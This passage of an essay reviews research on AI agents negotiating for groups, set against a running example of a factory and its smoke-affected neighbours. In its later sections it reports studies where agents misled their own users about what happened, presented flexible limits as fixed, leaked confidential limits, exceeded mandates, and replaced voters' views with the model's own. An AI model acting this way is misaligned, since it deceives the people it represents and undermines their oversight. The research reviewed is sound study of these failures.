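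Agreement can also hide a conflict. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as the goal that should shape deliberation. It also cites critics who complain that technological fixes take the politics out of political questions. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the Habermas Machine's statistical results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. A resident who thinks no payment can justify making children ill may prefer an open dispute to a carefully worded compromise. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear record of what the group still disagrees about.

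Neutrality causes the most trouble when one side doesn't know how much it could ask for. In the poorer of the two towns considered earlier, families would each accept 600 to tolerate the smoke, while families in the richer town would want 5,000. A mediator could propose 700, and both the company and the poorer families would accept. An advocate would tell those families what the richer town was asking and advise them to hold out for more, but a mediator couldn't do that without taking sides.

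### The two designs in the factory dispute

| | Rival delegates | One mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Ending night deliveries | Each side has a reason to hide its figures, so the delegates may miss the trade | It can find the trade if both sides are honest |
| False limits | They can end the talks | They can end the talks or shift the proposed price |
| Advice to hold out for more | The households' delegate can give it | It cannot advise one side and stay neutral |
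| The nearest households | Their protection depends on the group's mandate | Their protection depends on the mediator's rules |
| A biased system | The other side's delegate can challenge it | Both sides receive the same biased proposal |
| The village downwind | No delegate speaks for it | It can consult the village if its rules require this |

Households that already know their rights and alternatives have more to gain from a mediator, because their main problem is finding terms that both sides can accept. Other households would do better to get partisan advice first. Forethought's hybrid offers both mediation and partisan advice, but it places a skilled negotiator between each group and the mediator. A negotiator that served its group well would misreport the worst terms the group would accept whenever it expected the group to gain from that.

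## Can an agent learn what a group wants and hold to it?

Rival advocates need to know what their own side wants, with or without a mediator between them. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can do this for individuals, which is easier than for a group because one person can say whether the agent got it right.

### Learning one person's views

Before the thirty Stanford students sent agents into a mock legislature, they tried to teach the agents their views. The students voted on ten real shareholder proposals before class, without knowing that their votes would later be used to test the agents. Each student then talked to an agent about how they liked to vote. Software saved what they said and added it to the instructions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Free Systems reports that the agents matched their students' earlier votes 62 per cent of the time on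 average, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips. Two agents matched all ten votes.

One of the two successful students began with a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked for ten quick questions that it predicted she would find hard. It moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions, then told the agent to argue with him to test whether he could defend his answers. It occasionally summarised what it had learned, and he responded. Other methods looked just as thoughtful but did not produce a perfect score. One student wrote long rules for five topics, with exceptions, and another had Claude read the newsletters she followed and write a statement of her values.

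Thirty students and ten votes are too few to show which method works. If all thirty agents had flipped coins, two or more would get perfect scores in about one class in 2,500. (Free Systems gives odds of about 1 in 4,600, which is the figure for 22 agents.) But if every agent had the same 62 per cent chance of matching each vote, however its owner had trained it, two or more perfect scores would occur in about one class in 40. Coin flips are also a weak baseline. If seven students in ten voted the same way on a typical proposal, an agent that knew nothing about its owner could match 70 per cent of votes by following the majority.

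Longer interviews seem to help. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave language models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The models predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used much less information about each person. During Brazil's 2022 election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposed by the two main presidential candidates. Six language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that assumed everyone would back every proposal from their own side's candidate. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of answers also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. A neighbourhood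 could use this method to survey a few hundred households and estimate the views of the rest.

No one in these tests was asked to name a price. A delegate for the factory's neighbours needs to know how much money a family would accept and what the family would give up for quiet nights. Both are harder to infer from yes-or-no answers.

Models also guess worse about some people than about others. In 2025, Angelina Wang and colleagues compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When the models answered as members of a group, they tended to sound like outsiders imitating it, and their answers varied less than those of real members. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) raises a similar concern about small investors, and adds that people may stop paying attention once an AI votes for them, in which case nobody would notice its mistakes.

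Organisations that have already written down their principles are easier for an agent to imitate. In another Free Systems experiment, *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, an agent given the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 shareholder proposals. But small changes to its instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how closely it matched ISS. A union with a rulebook and decades of contracts is in a similar position to ISS, whereas ten thousand households that have never met have no rulebook to start from. Even with a rulebook, whoever turns it into instructions gains some influence over the outcome.

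### A group has no single preference to copy

Even an agent that understood every household perfectly would not know what the group wanted. In the earlier choice between cash, a filter and quiet nights, the neighbours' majority preferences went round in a circle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can rule out every problem of this kind. When there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three modest conditions:

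- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member always gets their way.

The problem is less severe when the group only has to decide how much money to hold out for. The options then run from low to high, and majority votes need not cycle among them. But the result is the amount preferred by the household in the middle, however much the others stand to lose.

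Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 households would accept 400 each for the extra smoke, and the other 4,000 need 1,400 each. The households' losses still total 8 million. A majority votes to let the delegate accept 500 per household, so the delegate settles for 5 million. The 6,000 gain 100 each and the 4,000 lose 900 each, which leaves the group 3 million worse off. The factory gains 7 million, so the deal still produces the full surplus of 4 million, and measuring only the surplus would not reveal the group's loss.

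| Mandate | Least the delegate may accept | Result if the factory pays exactly that |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, equal shares | 5 million (500 each) | 6,000 households gain 100 each and 4,000 lose 900 each |
| Total loss, equal shares | 8 million (800 each) | 6,000 gain 400 each and 4,000 lose 600 each |
| A veto for everyone, equal shares | 14 million (1,400 each) | No deal, because the factory will pay at most 12 million |
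| A veto for everyone, shares matched to losses | 8 million (400 or 1,400 each) | Every household breaks even |

A mandate based on total losses protects the group as a whole but not its worst-affected members. A veto protects those members too, but if shares are equal, it blocks a deal worth 4 million. Matching shares to losses avoids both problems. With 9 million, for example, the delegate could get 500 for each mildly affected household and 1,500 for each badly affected one, so everyone would gain 100. But every household then has a reason to claim the larger sum.

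A delegate also needs to keep track of these differences during the talks. A model of the typical household would reproduce the majority's figure of 400, while a model of the average household would use 800, which matches no household's figure. Gudiño-Rosero argues that an AI representation of a group should preserve the disagreements among its members, and models Swiss political parties this way. Each lawmaker gets a separate agent linked to their parliamentary record, and the agents for one party then deliberate with one another. A neighbourhood could likewise keep an agent for each household and check every offer against all of them. Most households, though, have no public record comparable to a lawmaker's speeches and votes, so they would have to supply the information themselves.

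### Why groups bargain harder and then hand over control

Disagreement within a group also changes what its members want from the other side. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) models a group that repeatedly makes offers to an outside party whose costs the group doesn't know.

Residents might offer a factory money each year to stop its night deliveries. They think the factory is equally likely to be flexible, accepting 100 from each resident, or stubborn, accepting no less than 300 from each. In a single year, a resident who values quiet nights at 600 would rather offer 300, because a certain gain of 300 is better on average than an even chance of gaining 500. A resident who values them at 400 would rather offer 100, because an even chance of gaining 300 is better on average than a certain gain of 100.

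How much each resident values quiet nights changes from year to year, so nobody knows whose view will prevail next time. A low offer now helps because the factory's answer shows whether it is flexible or stubborn, and next year the residents will all agree on what to pay. They must still offer somewhat more than 100, or a flexible factory will refuse in order to look stubborn. Anesi and Buisseret prove that members who may not control future offers therefore favour tougher offers than they would make alone. Earlier laboratory experiments also found that groups bargain more aggressively than individuals, but researchers usually treated this as a quirk of group psychology.

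Tougher offers fail more often, and this can lead members to give up their votes. Suppose five residents decide by majority. Two care little about quiet this year and want the low offer, while two care a great deal and want the offer that is sure to succeed. The fifth prefers the low offer while others might outvote her later, but would choose the sure one if she controlled all later offers. The two who want the sure offer can therefore win her over by giving her sole control, and the three of them form a majority. Anesi and Buisseret prove that if the talks go on indefinitely, a group is certain to end up with a single member in charge, even if it starts by requiring unanimity.

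This result assumes that members care mainly about the near future, that their stakes vary, that the outside party's costs sometimes change, that a deal is always worth making, and that the group can use its current rules to rewrite them at any time. It doesn't depend on how long it takes to consult members. They surrender their votes because disagreement makes them lose deals, so they would still be tempted to do so even if an AI delegate could poll everyone instantly. An outside limit, such as a law requiring unions to hold regular elections, might remove that temptation. For a group with an AI delegate, such a limit would have to cover who may change the mandate.

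### Keeping to a mandate under pressure

Agents have trouble following even a precise mandate from one person. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations based on the duties that American law places on human agents.

In each one, an agent bargains for a simulated person over something like a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. The mandate sets terms the agent may accept alone and a limit it must never cross, and the agent must ask about anything in between. For example, a delegate for the factory's neighbours might be allowed to accept 10 million or more, but have to ask about offers between 8 and 10 million and refuse anything lower. The agent also holds private facts, and sometimes documents it may share only with permission. In 30 per cent of situations, the person tightens the limit at the third turn. In 10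 per cent of the negotiations, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

The other side follows a script. It improves its offer when the agent produces relevant evidence, but if the agent reveals its limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions. Liu combined 252 situations with seven bargaining tactics, including low opening offers, false deadlines and requests for unnecessary personal details. The final test used 1,435 of the resulting 1,764 negotiations.

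An agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without crossing the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. A simple program that Liu wrote for comparison succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while the success rates of seventeen open-weight language models ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. The models reached 13,755 agreements in total, 48 per cent of which involved at least one breach. Even the model with the highest success rate committed a breach in 18 per cent of its agreements. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful, but reaching an agreement did not guarantee that the agent had represented its client properly.

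Most models were far better at respecting the limit than at keeping it secret. In one case, a company offered a $140 credit on an internet bill. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145. The company settled at $145, her limit. When Liu made the comparison program add one sentence stating its limit, its average gain fell from 70 per cent of the best possible result to zero.

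The tightened limits matter for groups because members may well change their minds during talks. Of the agreements models reached after the change, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one.

Liu had little success in improving one model's behaviour. A checklist of duties made no clear difference. Separate code blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did not inspect messages and so could not stop the agent from revealing secrets. Stricter instructions from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent.

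These figures may overstate the problem for the best agents. Liu tested no leading commercial model and turned off extended reasoning in the models that allowed it. The script also exploits a slip more fully than today's AI negotiators usually do. In other ways the test was easier than representing a group, since each agent served one client whose limit was a single clear number. A delegate for 10,000 households would have to keep much more information confidential and work from a mandate that was open to interpretation.

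### Agents that bargain differently when their user is present

One possible remedy is closer supervision. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested its effects by running the same seven negotiation games, ranging from splitting $100 to selling a car, with and without a user present. In the runs without a user, the agent received a written description of what the user wanted. In the others, it had to learn this in a private conversation with the user, who was played by another language model. It could consult the user again during the talks and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The study covered eight models and 11,200 runs.

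Agents with a user present earned 13.7 per cent more on average. They made smaller concessions in six of the seven games and usually held out for longer. Their earnings did not clearly improve in the two games where players had to find trades across several items. The gain was 7 per cent when the user took part only in the opening conversation, and it disappeared when the user replied only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you". This suggests that a careful briefing before the talks could give a group roughly half the benefit of consulting its members throughout.

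But agents with users also misbehaved towards the other side more often, in 5.5 per cent of negotiations compared with 2.6 per cent for agents without users, mostly by getting facts about the negotiation wrong. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 per cent of runs, up from 3 per cent. One user called their figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

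Agents misled their own users too. In 13 per cent of negotiations they misreported what had happened or left out an important alternative. One urged its user to accept a price, saying the seller would go no lower, although the seller had never said so. When false claims of urgency and of actions taken are also counted, the rate of misconduct towards users ranged from 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of this improved the agents' results. When users gave no real guidance, agents still misled them in 8.6 per cent of negotiations, so demanding instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

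The comparison changes two things at once, the user's presence and the agent's information, because the agent can learn what the user wants only from the user. The users were also simulated, and real people might notice more or be easier to mislead. Another language model identified the misconduct. Pan and colleagues did not test groups, but a delegate that reports to thousands of members would have many more opportunities to give an inaccurate account.

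### Instructions or judgement

Strict instructions can backfire when the other side makes an unforeseen offer. Suppose the households tell their delegate to refuse anything below 8 million, and the factory offers 6 million plus a filter that halves the harm. The group would receive 6 million and lose 4 million from the remaining harm, for a gain of 2 million, the same as from a payment of 10 million without the filter. A delegate that followed its instructions literally would refuse the offer.

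Edmund Burke made the classic case for leaving such decisions to the representative when he told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Political theorists call a representative who follows their own judgment a trustee and one who follows voters' wishes a delegate, and an AI agent could act as either.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two approaches. They had a language model invent 100 American voters, then asked four models to vote for each of them on 15 policies. In one version, the models predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee version, they estimated how good each outcome would be for the person. One method scored a yes vote and a no vote from 0 to 100 in each of six five-year periods, then added up the scores with a weight *α* between 0 and 1:

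*U* = *u*0 + *α·u*1 + *α*²*·u*2 + … + *α*⁵*·u*5

A low *α* gives more weight to the near future, while an *α* of 1 weights all thirty years equally. Suppose accepting the factory's money scores 80 for a family in the first five years and 40 in each later five-year period, because of the smoke, while refusing scores 50 in every period. Accepting has the higher total when *α* is 0.5, by about 119 to 98, but refusing does when *α* is 1, by 300 to 280.

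When the trustee version gave most weight to the long term, its votes moved towards expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and carbon emissions, and towards the model's default votes, those it cast when representing nobody in particular, on contested subjects. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. On contested subjects, the votes cast for invented Republicans matched the model's default 19 per cent of the time when the model predicted their choices, but 62 per cent when it judged their interests. For voters earning under $50,000, the match rose from 54 to 76 per cent.

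The apparent improvement on expert subjects is hard to interpret because the models' own positions on those subjects already matched the experts'. A model that replaced the voter's opinion with its own would have produced the same pattern. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well.

The shift among low-income voters is a warning for groups like the families who would accept 600 to live with the smoke. A trustee might refuse the offer to protect their health. That could be wise, but it could also override the families' better-informed judgment of how being behind on the rent will affect them. Burke's voters could at least question him and vote him out. The opinions of a language model that residents rent come from its developer's training, and the factory's delegate may have the same ones.

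A delegate can use its judgement more safely to find options than to commit the group. The households' delegate could recognise that the filter offer was as good as 10 million, explain why, and ask before accepting. In the class's legislature, an agent abandoned the proposal its owner cared about most. Free Systems concludes from this that an agent needs to know how strongly its principal holds a view as well as what the view is.

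### What ratification can and cannot repair

An agent can ask one person before accepting a deal, but a group usually has to hold a vote. *Representing a democratic constituency in negotiations* (Cardona and Ponsati, 2015) compares representatives who have full authority with those whose agreements need a vote. A group can protect itself by choosing its representative carefully or by setting the majority needed to approve an agreement.

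A vote can stop an agreement that falls below the group's limit or ignores a change in the mandate, but it can't recover what the delegate gave away during the talks. If the delegate has revealed the 8 million limit and the factory will pay only 8.1 million, the members can choose only between a gain of 0.1 million and no deal. Members also can't vote on a good offer that the delegate rejected and never mentioned.

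Voters also need an accurate account of the deal. In Pan and colleagues' games, users had to approve every agreement, but they saw only the conversation with their own agent, not the negotiation. A group could do better by having a few members, or a separate AI system, read the full record and write the summary for the ballot. The delegate would then no longer control what voters knew about its work.

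The need for members' approval can strengthen a group's position. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. If members will clearly vote down anything under 10 million, their delegate can truthfully say so, and the factory must pay that much or lose the deal. But a high approval threshold can make agreement impossible. With equal shares, a deal that needs 60 per cent of the households can pass at just over 400 each, or about 4 million in total. If it needs 61 per cent, it must also satisfy some of the badly affected households, which raises the price to 14 million, and the factory walks away.

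Ratification may even help both sides. Rota Graziosi (2009) models two countries that each appoint a representative more conservative than their own population, to bargain harder. Because both do this, they lose the gains from cooperating. In the model, a referendum on the final agreement would leave both better off.

A simple majority vote does not protect the 4,000 households that need 1,400 each, just as it did not protect those nearest the chimney, because the 5 million agreement would pass by 6,000 votes to 4,000. Separate votes for the two sets of households would block that agreement but allow the 9 million one with shares matched to losses, provided that the group sorted households by facts others could check.

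## Do equally capable agents reach good agreements?

An agent with a clear mandate still has to reach terms with the other side's agent. The fairest test gives both sides equally capable models, so that a difference in skill can't explain a lopsided result. Most such experiments measure how much of the possible surplus the agents create, and fewer measure who receives it.

### Three players and a pile of chips

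In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then had AI agents play from the same starting positions. Each player begins with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has a private value for every other colour, anywhere from 10 cents to a dollar. So a player who values blue chips at 20 cents can gain by trading them for green chips with a player who values blue at 90 cents. The players take turns proposing swaps, three each, and the other two accept or refuse without discussion.

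The benchmark is the largest total gain that a planner could arrange without leaving anyone worse off, if the planner knew every player's values. No bargaining procedure can guarantee that gain when values are private, so if players score 60 per cent, carelessness may not explain the missing 40.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the benchmark, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) achieved 62 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 per cent, depending on the version. Programs written specially for the game did best, at 74 to 80 per cent. Each lists the values the other players might have, crosses out those their past answers rule out, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

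People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. This generosity did not lower GPT-4o's score because each group contained only one kind of player, so whatever one copy gave away, another received. If a union and an employer both used such an agent, the combined result could look as good as a human one even if one side made most of the concessions.

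Qian and colleagues also tried a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it could not reliably propose valid trades. With more elaborate instructions, the same model later beat people at the game, achieving 59.5 per cent of the possible gain to their 53.7 per cent. *Choose Your Agent* gave 243 people access to this improved version as an adviser that suggested each move, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that moved by itself. Each person played one game with each form and could ignore it on any turn.

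Groups with access to delegates achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the possible gain than earlier groups that had played without AI. Coaches added 2.6 points and advisers 0.6, which could easily be chance. Even the delegate result is not statistically significant by the usual standard after correction for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10, when the usual threshold is 0.05). Yet 44 per cent of participants said they would choose the adviser for another game, and only 19 per cent the delegate. One participant liked the adviser because "I still have full control".

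That control seems to have led to worse results for the players. They changed 29 per cent of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Fewer than a third of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach.

People who never let the delegate make an offer still gained about 22 per cent more than players in the groups without AI. They made up about a third of the players in these games but, by the study's figures, received roughly half of the total improvement. Skilled players may simply have preferred to play for themselves. Another possibility is that the delegates' proposals gave everyone better trades to choose from, but trades that began with an adviser's suggestion were almost as good, and non-users in the adviser games gained nothing. The 22 per cent difference, too, could be due to chance after statistical correction.

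*Choose Your Agent* found an advantage in leaving the delegate alone, whereas Pan and colleagues found that agents earned more when a user was present. These results seem to conflict, but Pan and colleagues counted what each agent won for its own user, while the clearest benefit in *Choose Your Agent* was in the group's total. Pan and colleagues also saw no clear gain in games with several items to trade, like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. A bargaining committee that edits every offer its delegate makes might therefore get a better price but miss exchanges that would have helped both sides.

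### A contract with a known best answer

Nobody has worked out the best strategy for the chip game, but economists have done so for the simpler game used in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer can resell them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 40 or 80 units. For up to ten rounds, the two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and a deal loses value with each round of delay. The benchmark is the game's equilibrium, in which the two sides settle in 1.25 rounds on average.

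In the main test, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself, in 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations. They reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before losses from delay. But they took almost three rounds to agree, and after those losses they kept 66 per cent of the possible surplus, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium.

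Some of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. A seller can find out which kind of buyer it faces by opening with terms that a buyer with high demand would accept and a buyer with low demand would refuse. The models instead proposed about 60 units, the average of the two cases, and haggled from there. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so an extra round may not matter. It matters much more if a delegate has to take every offer to a members' meeting.

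In this game a deal was always worth making and both sides had the information to know it, so the high rate of agreement is less impressive than it looks. The factory and its neighbours, by contrast, may be unsure whether any deal is worth making, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility proof depends on that uncertainty.

Equal capability also helps little if both models are weak. When GPT-4o-mini bargained with a copy of itself, 36 per cent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although the instructions forbade this. This never happened when each company's most capable model bargained with a copy of itself, but it did happen in 3 of the 480 negotiations in which Alibaba's best model sold to another company's best model.

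Two copies of a model have the same skill, but they often divided the surplus unequally. The buyer's share depended heavily on which company had made the model:

| Company | Most capable model | Middle model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

When Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, played both sides, the seller kept only 9 per cent. That would be alarming for a factory and its neighbours who both hired the model, because which of them is the buyer depends partly on how the deal is described. The factory could be buying permission to pollute, or the neighbours could be buying clean air. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label, since the buyer also had private information. But it shows that giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee an even deal. Giving each side the best model from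 a different company doesn't guarantee one either. In those pairings, swapping which model bought and which sold moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

Impatience had the largest effect on how the surplus was split, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the effect was weaker than in theory. In equilibrium, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller would get about 13 per cent of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40 per cent. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller would get 91 per cent, but the models' buyers got 71 per cent. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares people with four language models, also finds that the models adjust too little to bargaining power. They kept to extreme positions however strong or weak their side was, whereas people adapted.

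This could help groups that need a quick agreement. In the earlier example using Rubinstein's model, impatient households got only 17 per cent of the surplus they shared with the factory, and agents like these might get them more. But the households would be relying on the factory's delegate to overlook an advantage, and the factory could instruct it not to.

Groups could also tell their delegates how patiently to bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that a delegate can bargain as though delay did little harm even if its principal is in a hurry, and finds that choosing the delegate's level of patience well noticeably improves the principal's result. However, the software told both agents how patient each side was. A real factory would have no reason to believe what the households' delegate claimed about their patience.

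### Why ruthless agents walked away with little

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested agents that ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, but followed different instructions. They invited people to write the agents' prompts and had each agent bargain with all the others over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The final version of the study, published in *PNAS* in 2026, covers 182,812 negotiations between agents written by 286 people. The first version, with about 120,000 negotiations, describes the results in most detail. The contest ranked the agents against one another on the value they won, the value they created for both sides, the impression they left, and their speed. Neither version compares the agents with a theoretical ideal.

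Another language model scored every prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions, they also won more points on average. But when they made a deal, they got worse terms than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but those deals created less value overall.

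An agent earns nothing from talks that fail. One contestant wrote an agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and care only about winning. According to GlobeNewswire, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it won little. Suppose a ruthless delegate for the factory's neighbours wins 3 million of the 4 million surplus when it closes a deal, but closes only 40 per cent of the time, while a warm one wins 1.8 million and closes 80 per cent of the time. The ruthless delegate would average 1.2 million per negotiation and the warm one 1.44 million.

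Warmth didn't have to mean softness. The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" put building rapport above everything else, but also told the agent to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well on every measure except speed, for which the press release gives no result. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before each negotiation by reasoning through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. (The agent that won the most value for itself used a different method, tricking its opponents into revealing their limits.)

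Even the winner reached agreement in only 81 per cent of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the contest. In the supply-chain tests, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a copy of itself at least 90 per cent of the time. The games were different, so the gap could have several causes, but one is probably that contestants wrote their prompts to win, whereas the supply-chain agents had standard instructions. Interest groups would also write their prompts to win. Failing to agree also hurts some groups more than others. Neighbours with a right to refuse would keep their clean air but receive no payment, while a union whose talks collapse may face a strike or a lockout.

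### More parties and longer talks

Public disputes often have more than two sides. In 2023, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted a role-play exercise from negotiation courses. Six parties, including a developer, an environmental league and a trade union, bargain over a building project. Each agent had secret scores for the options on five issues and a minimum total to reach. To pass, a deal needed the support of five of the six parties, including the developer and one other party with a veto. Agents running on GPT-4, then the leading model, usually found a deal that passed, though much less often one that all six accepted. Agents running on GPT-3.5 usually failed. A single agent told to be greedy or to wreck the talks could spoil the result for the others.

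Both models are long out of date, but few experiments since have come closer to bargaining between interest groups. The "union" was just a list of scores, though, with no members who might disagree about them.

Newer models still struggle to negotiate in pairs, even when each could solve the problem alone. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents share a stock of materials such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need different mixtures. Each agent can send up to five messages before they place their orders separately. If the combined orders exceed the stock, neither gets anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, in every pairing. The experiment used only problems for which each model could find the best joint solution alone when shown both agents' projects.

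When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk achieved 63 per cent of the best possible joint reward, while pairs that could not talk achieved 18 per cent. But a quarter of the rounds in these conflicts still ended with orders that exceeded the stock.

Across all the games, an AI judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 42 per cent of the rounds that failed this way. In some cases, the agent that had proposed the split worked out a fresh plan when it placed its order and made no reference to its own proposal. In a further test with one pair of models, showing each agent the other's projects cut excessive orders from 12 to 8 per cent of rounds, but hardly changed how often agents abandoned agreements. (The judge matched human readers only moderately well, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

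A signed contract would prevent some of these failures, because it would commit both sides to the same written terms. The problem could return if the agents then had to carry out the contract for years, for example by scheduling the factory's deliveries around the hours promised to its neighbours.

Agents can also negotiate at length without settling much. Andrew Hall of Free Systems set up a legislature of Claude agents with different goals and gave them a fixed pool of tokens to allocate in each session. Their demands exceeded the pool, so they had to compromise. They could propose, debate and amend policies, and Hall encouraged them to design their own constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent nearly all their debating time on procedural amendments rather than policy, and expressed concern that they had created loopholes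 they could no longer track.

Hall had invited the agents to write rules, so agents with a narrower task might not drift this way. But few members would read 10,000 words of procedure, so ratifying a settlement of that length would be almost meaningless. A fixed agenda and a word limit would be simple precautions, although whoever sets the agenda gains some power over the result.

In Hall's second legislature, each of his thirty Stanford students had an agent with 100 tokens. The agents voted on three contested shareholder proposals and could buy one another's votes, with software enforcing every deal. The students could watch but not intervene. Many agents bought votes they already had, which doesn't change the result. If a proposal has 14 votes for and 16 against, its supporters need to win over two opponents.

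Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed in 1996 that a vote-buyer may need to pay existing supporters when a rival could tempt them away later. A binding deal in Hall's chamber would have protected against this. But Hall saw no sign that the agents had reasoned this way, and several students noticed that the payments followed no coherent plan.

One agent did trade well, selling its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and spending the tokens on the other two. A union and an employer would need this skill to bargain over many issues at once, but Hall accepts that a single success may have been a fluke. He also ran the class's legislature only once, and doesn't yet know how much the results depended on choices such as the number of tokens.

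### From games to groups

Every agent in these experiments bargained for one person or for a set of numbers. But a union's delegate has to bring its terms back to members who may reject them. That could make agreement rarer and also make a delegate like GPT-4o less generous, because it would have to explain to members why it traded five chips for one.

The stakes were small or imaginary. Participants in *Choose Your Agent* earned an average bonus of $4.50, and Hall's tokens had no value outside the game. He considers this a central problem, because legislators who trade votes have careers, money and constituents at stake. If a job or a child's health depended on the outcome, people would also give their agents stricter mandates, watch them more closely and pay for expert help, and the other side would do the same.

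Most of the negotiations were one-off, whereas unions and employers meet again every few years and can punish a broken promise. Vaccaro and colleagues leave open whether warmth would help more or less if agents remembered past dealings. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* used a repeated game, and a shared history helped two of the three models. However, when a pair had settled on a workable arrangement that could have been better, they repeated it unchanged 41 per cent of the time if they remembered each other, compared with 16 per cent if one agent's memory was reset each round. Agents that renewed a labour contract every three years might also carry over its weak clauses.

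The players in the chip game also knew the rules for valuing every outcome, whereas families near a factory seldom know what the smoke will do to them. The factory may dispute the air measurements, the medical studies or the number of people affected. A delegate in a pollution dispute would have to argue about this evidence, and it could lose money for its group by conceding a point long before anyone proposed a payment.

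An experiment with real groups would need many separate disputes, because 10,000 households bargaining with one factory produce only one result. Suppose human representatives settle 70 per cent of disputes and AI delegates would settle 85 per cent. Researchers would need about 120 disputes with each kind of representative to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. Few regions have 240 factories seeking permits, but some landlords have that many buildings. A housing association planning to renovate 240 blocks of flats could bargain with the residents of each one over working hours, noise and rent reductions. Researchers would randomly assign AI delegates to half the blocks and human ones to the rest.

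In the blocks with AI delegates, both sides would use the same model and have the same time to prepare. Before the talks, researchers would privately ask each household for the worst terms it would accept, and withhold the answers from both delegates so that nobody gained by exaggerating. They could then count how many households gained and how many lost, which the total surplus would not show. Residents would need the power to reject the terms, and the landlord would have to honour any they approved. Researchers would also need to ask people in neighbouring buildings whether the deal had harmed them, and return a year later to check whether both sides had kept to it.

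Another 120 blocks could go through the landlord's ordinary consultation, to show whether either kind of bargaining improves on what residents have now. The association would probably have to guarantee every household its standard compensation before anyone approved such a trial. This guarantee would protect residents from a bad delegate, but it would also give them a better disagreement point than many groups have, so the results would apply most clearly to groups that already have something to fall back on.

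## What happens when one side has the stronger agent?

Opposing groups will seldom use the same model. Anthropic measured how much a better model helps in Project Deal, a December 2025 market in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee received $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded over Slack without consulting the employees again.

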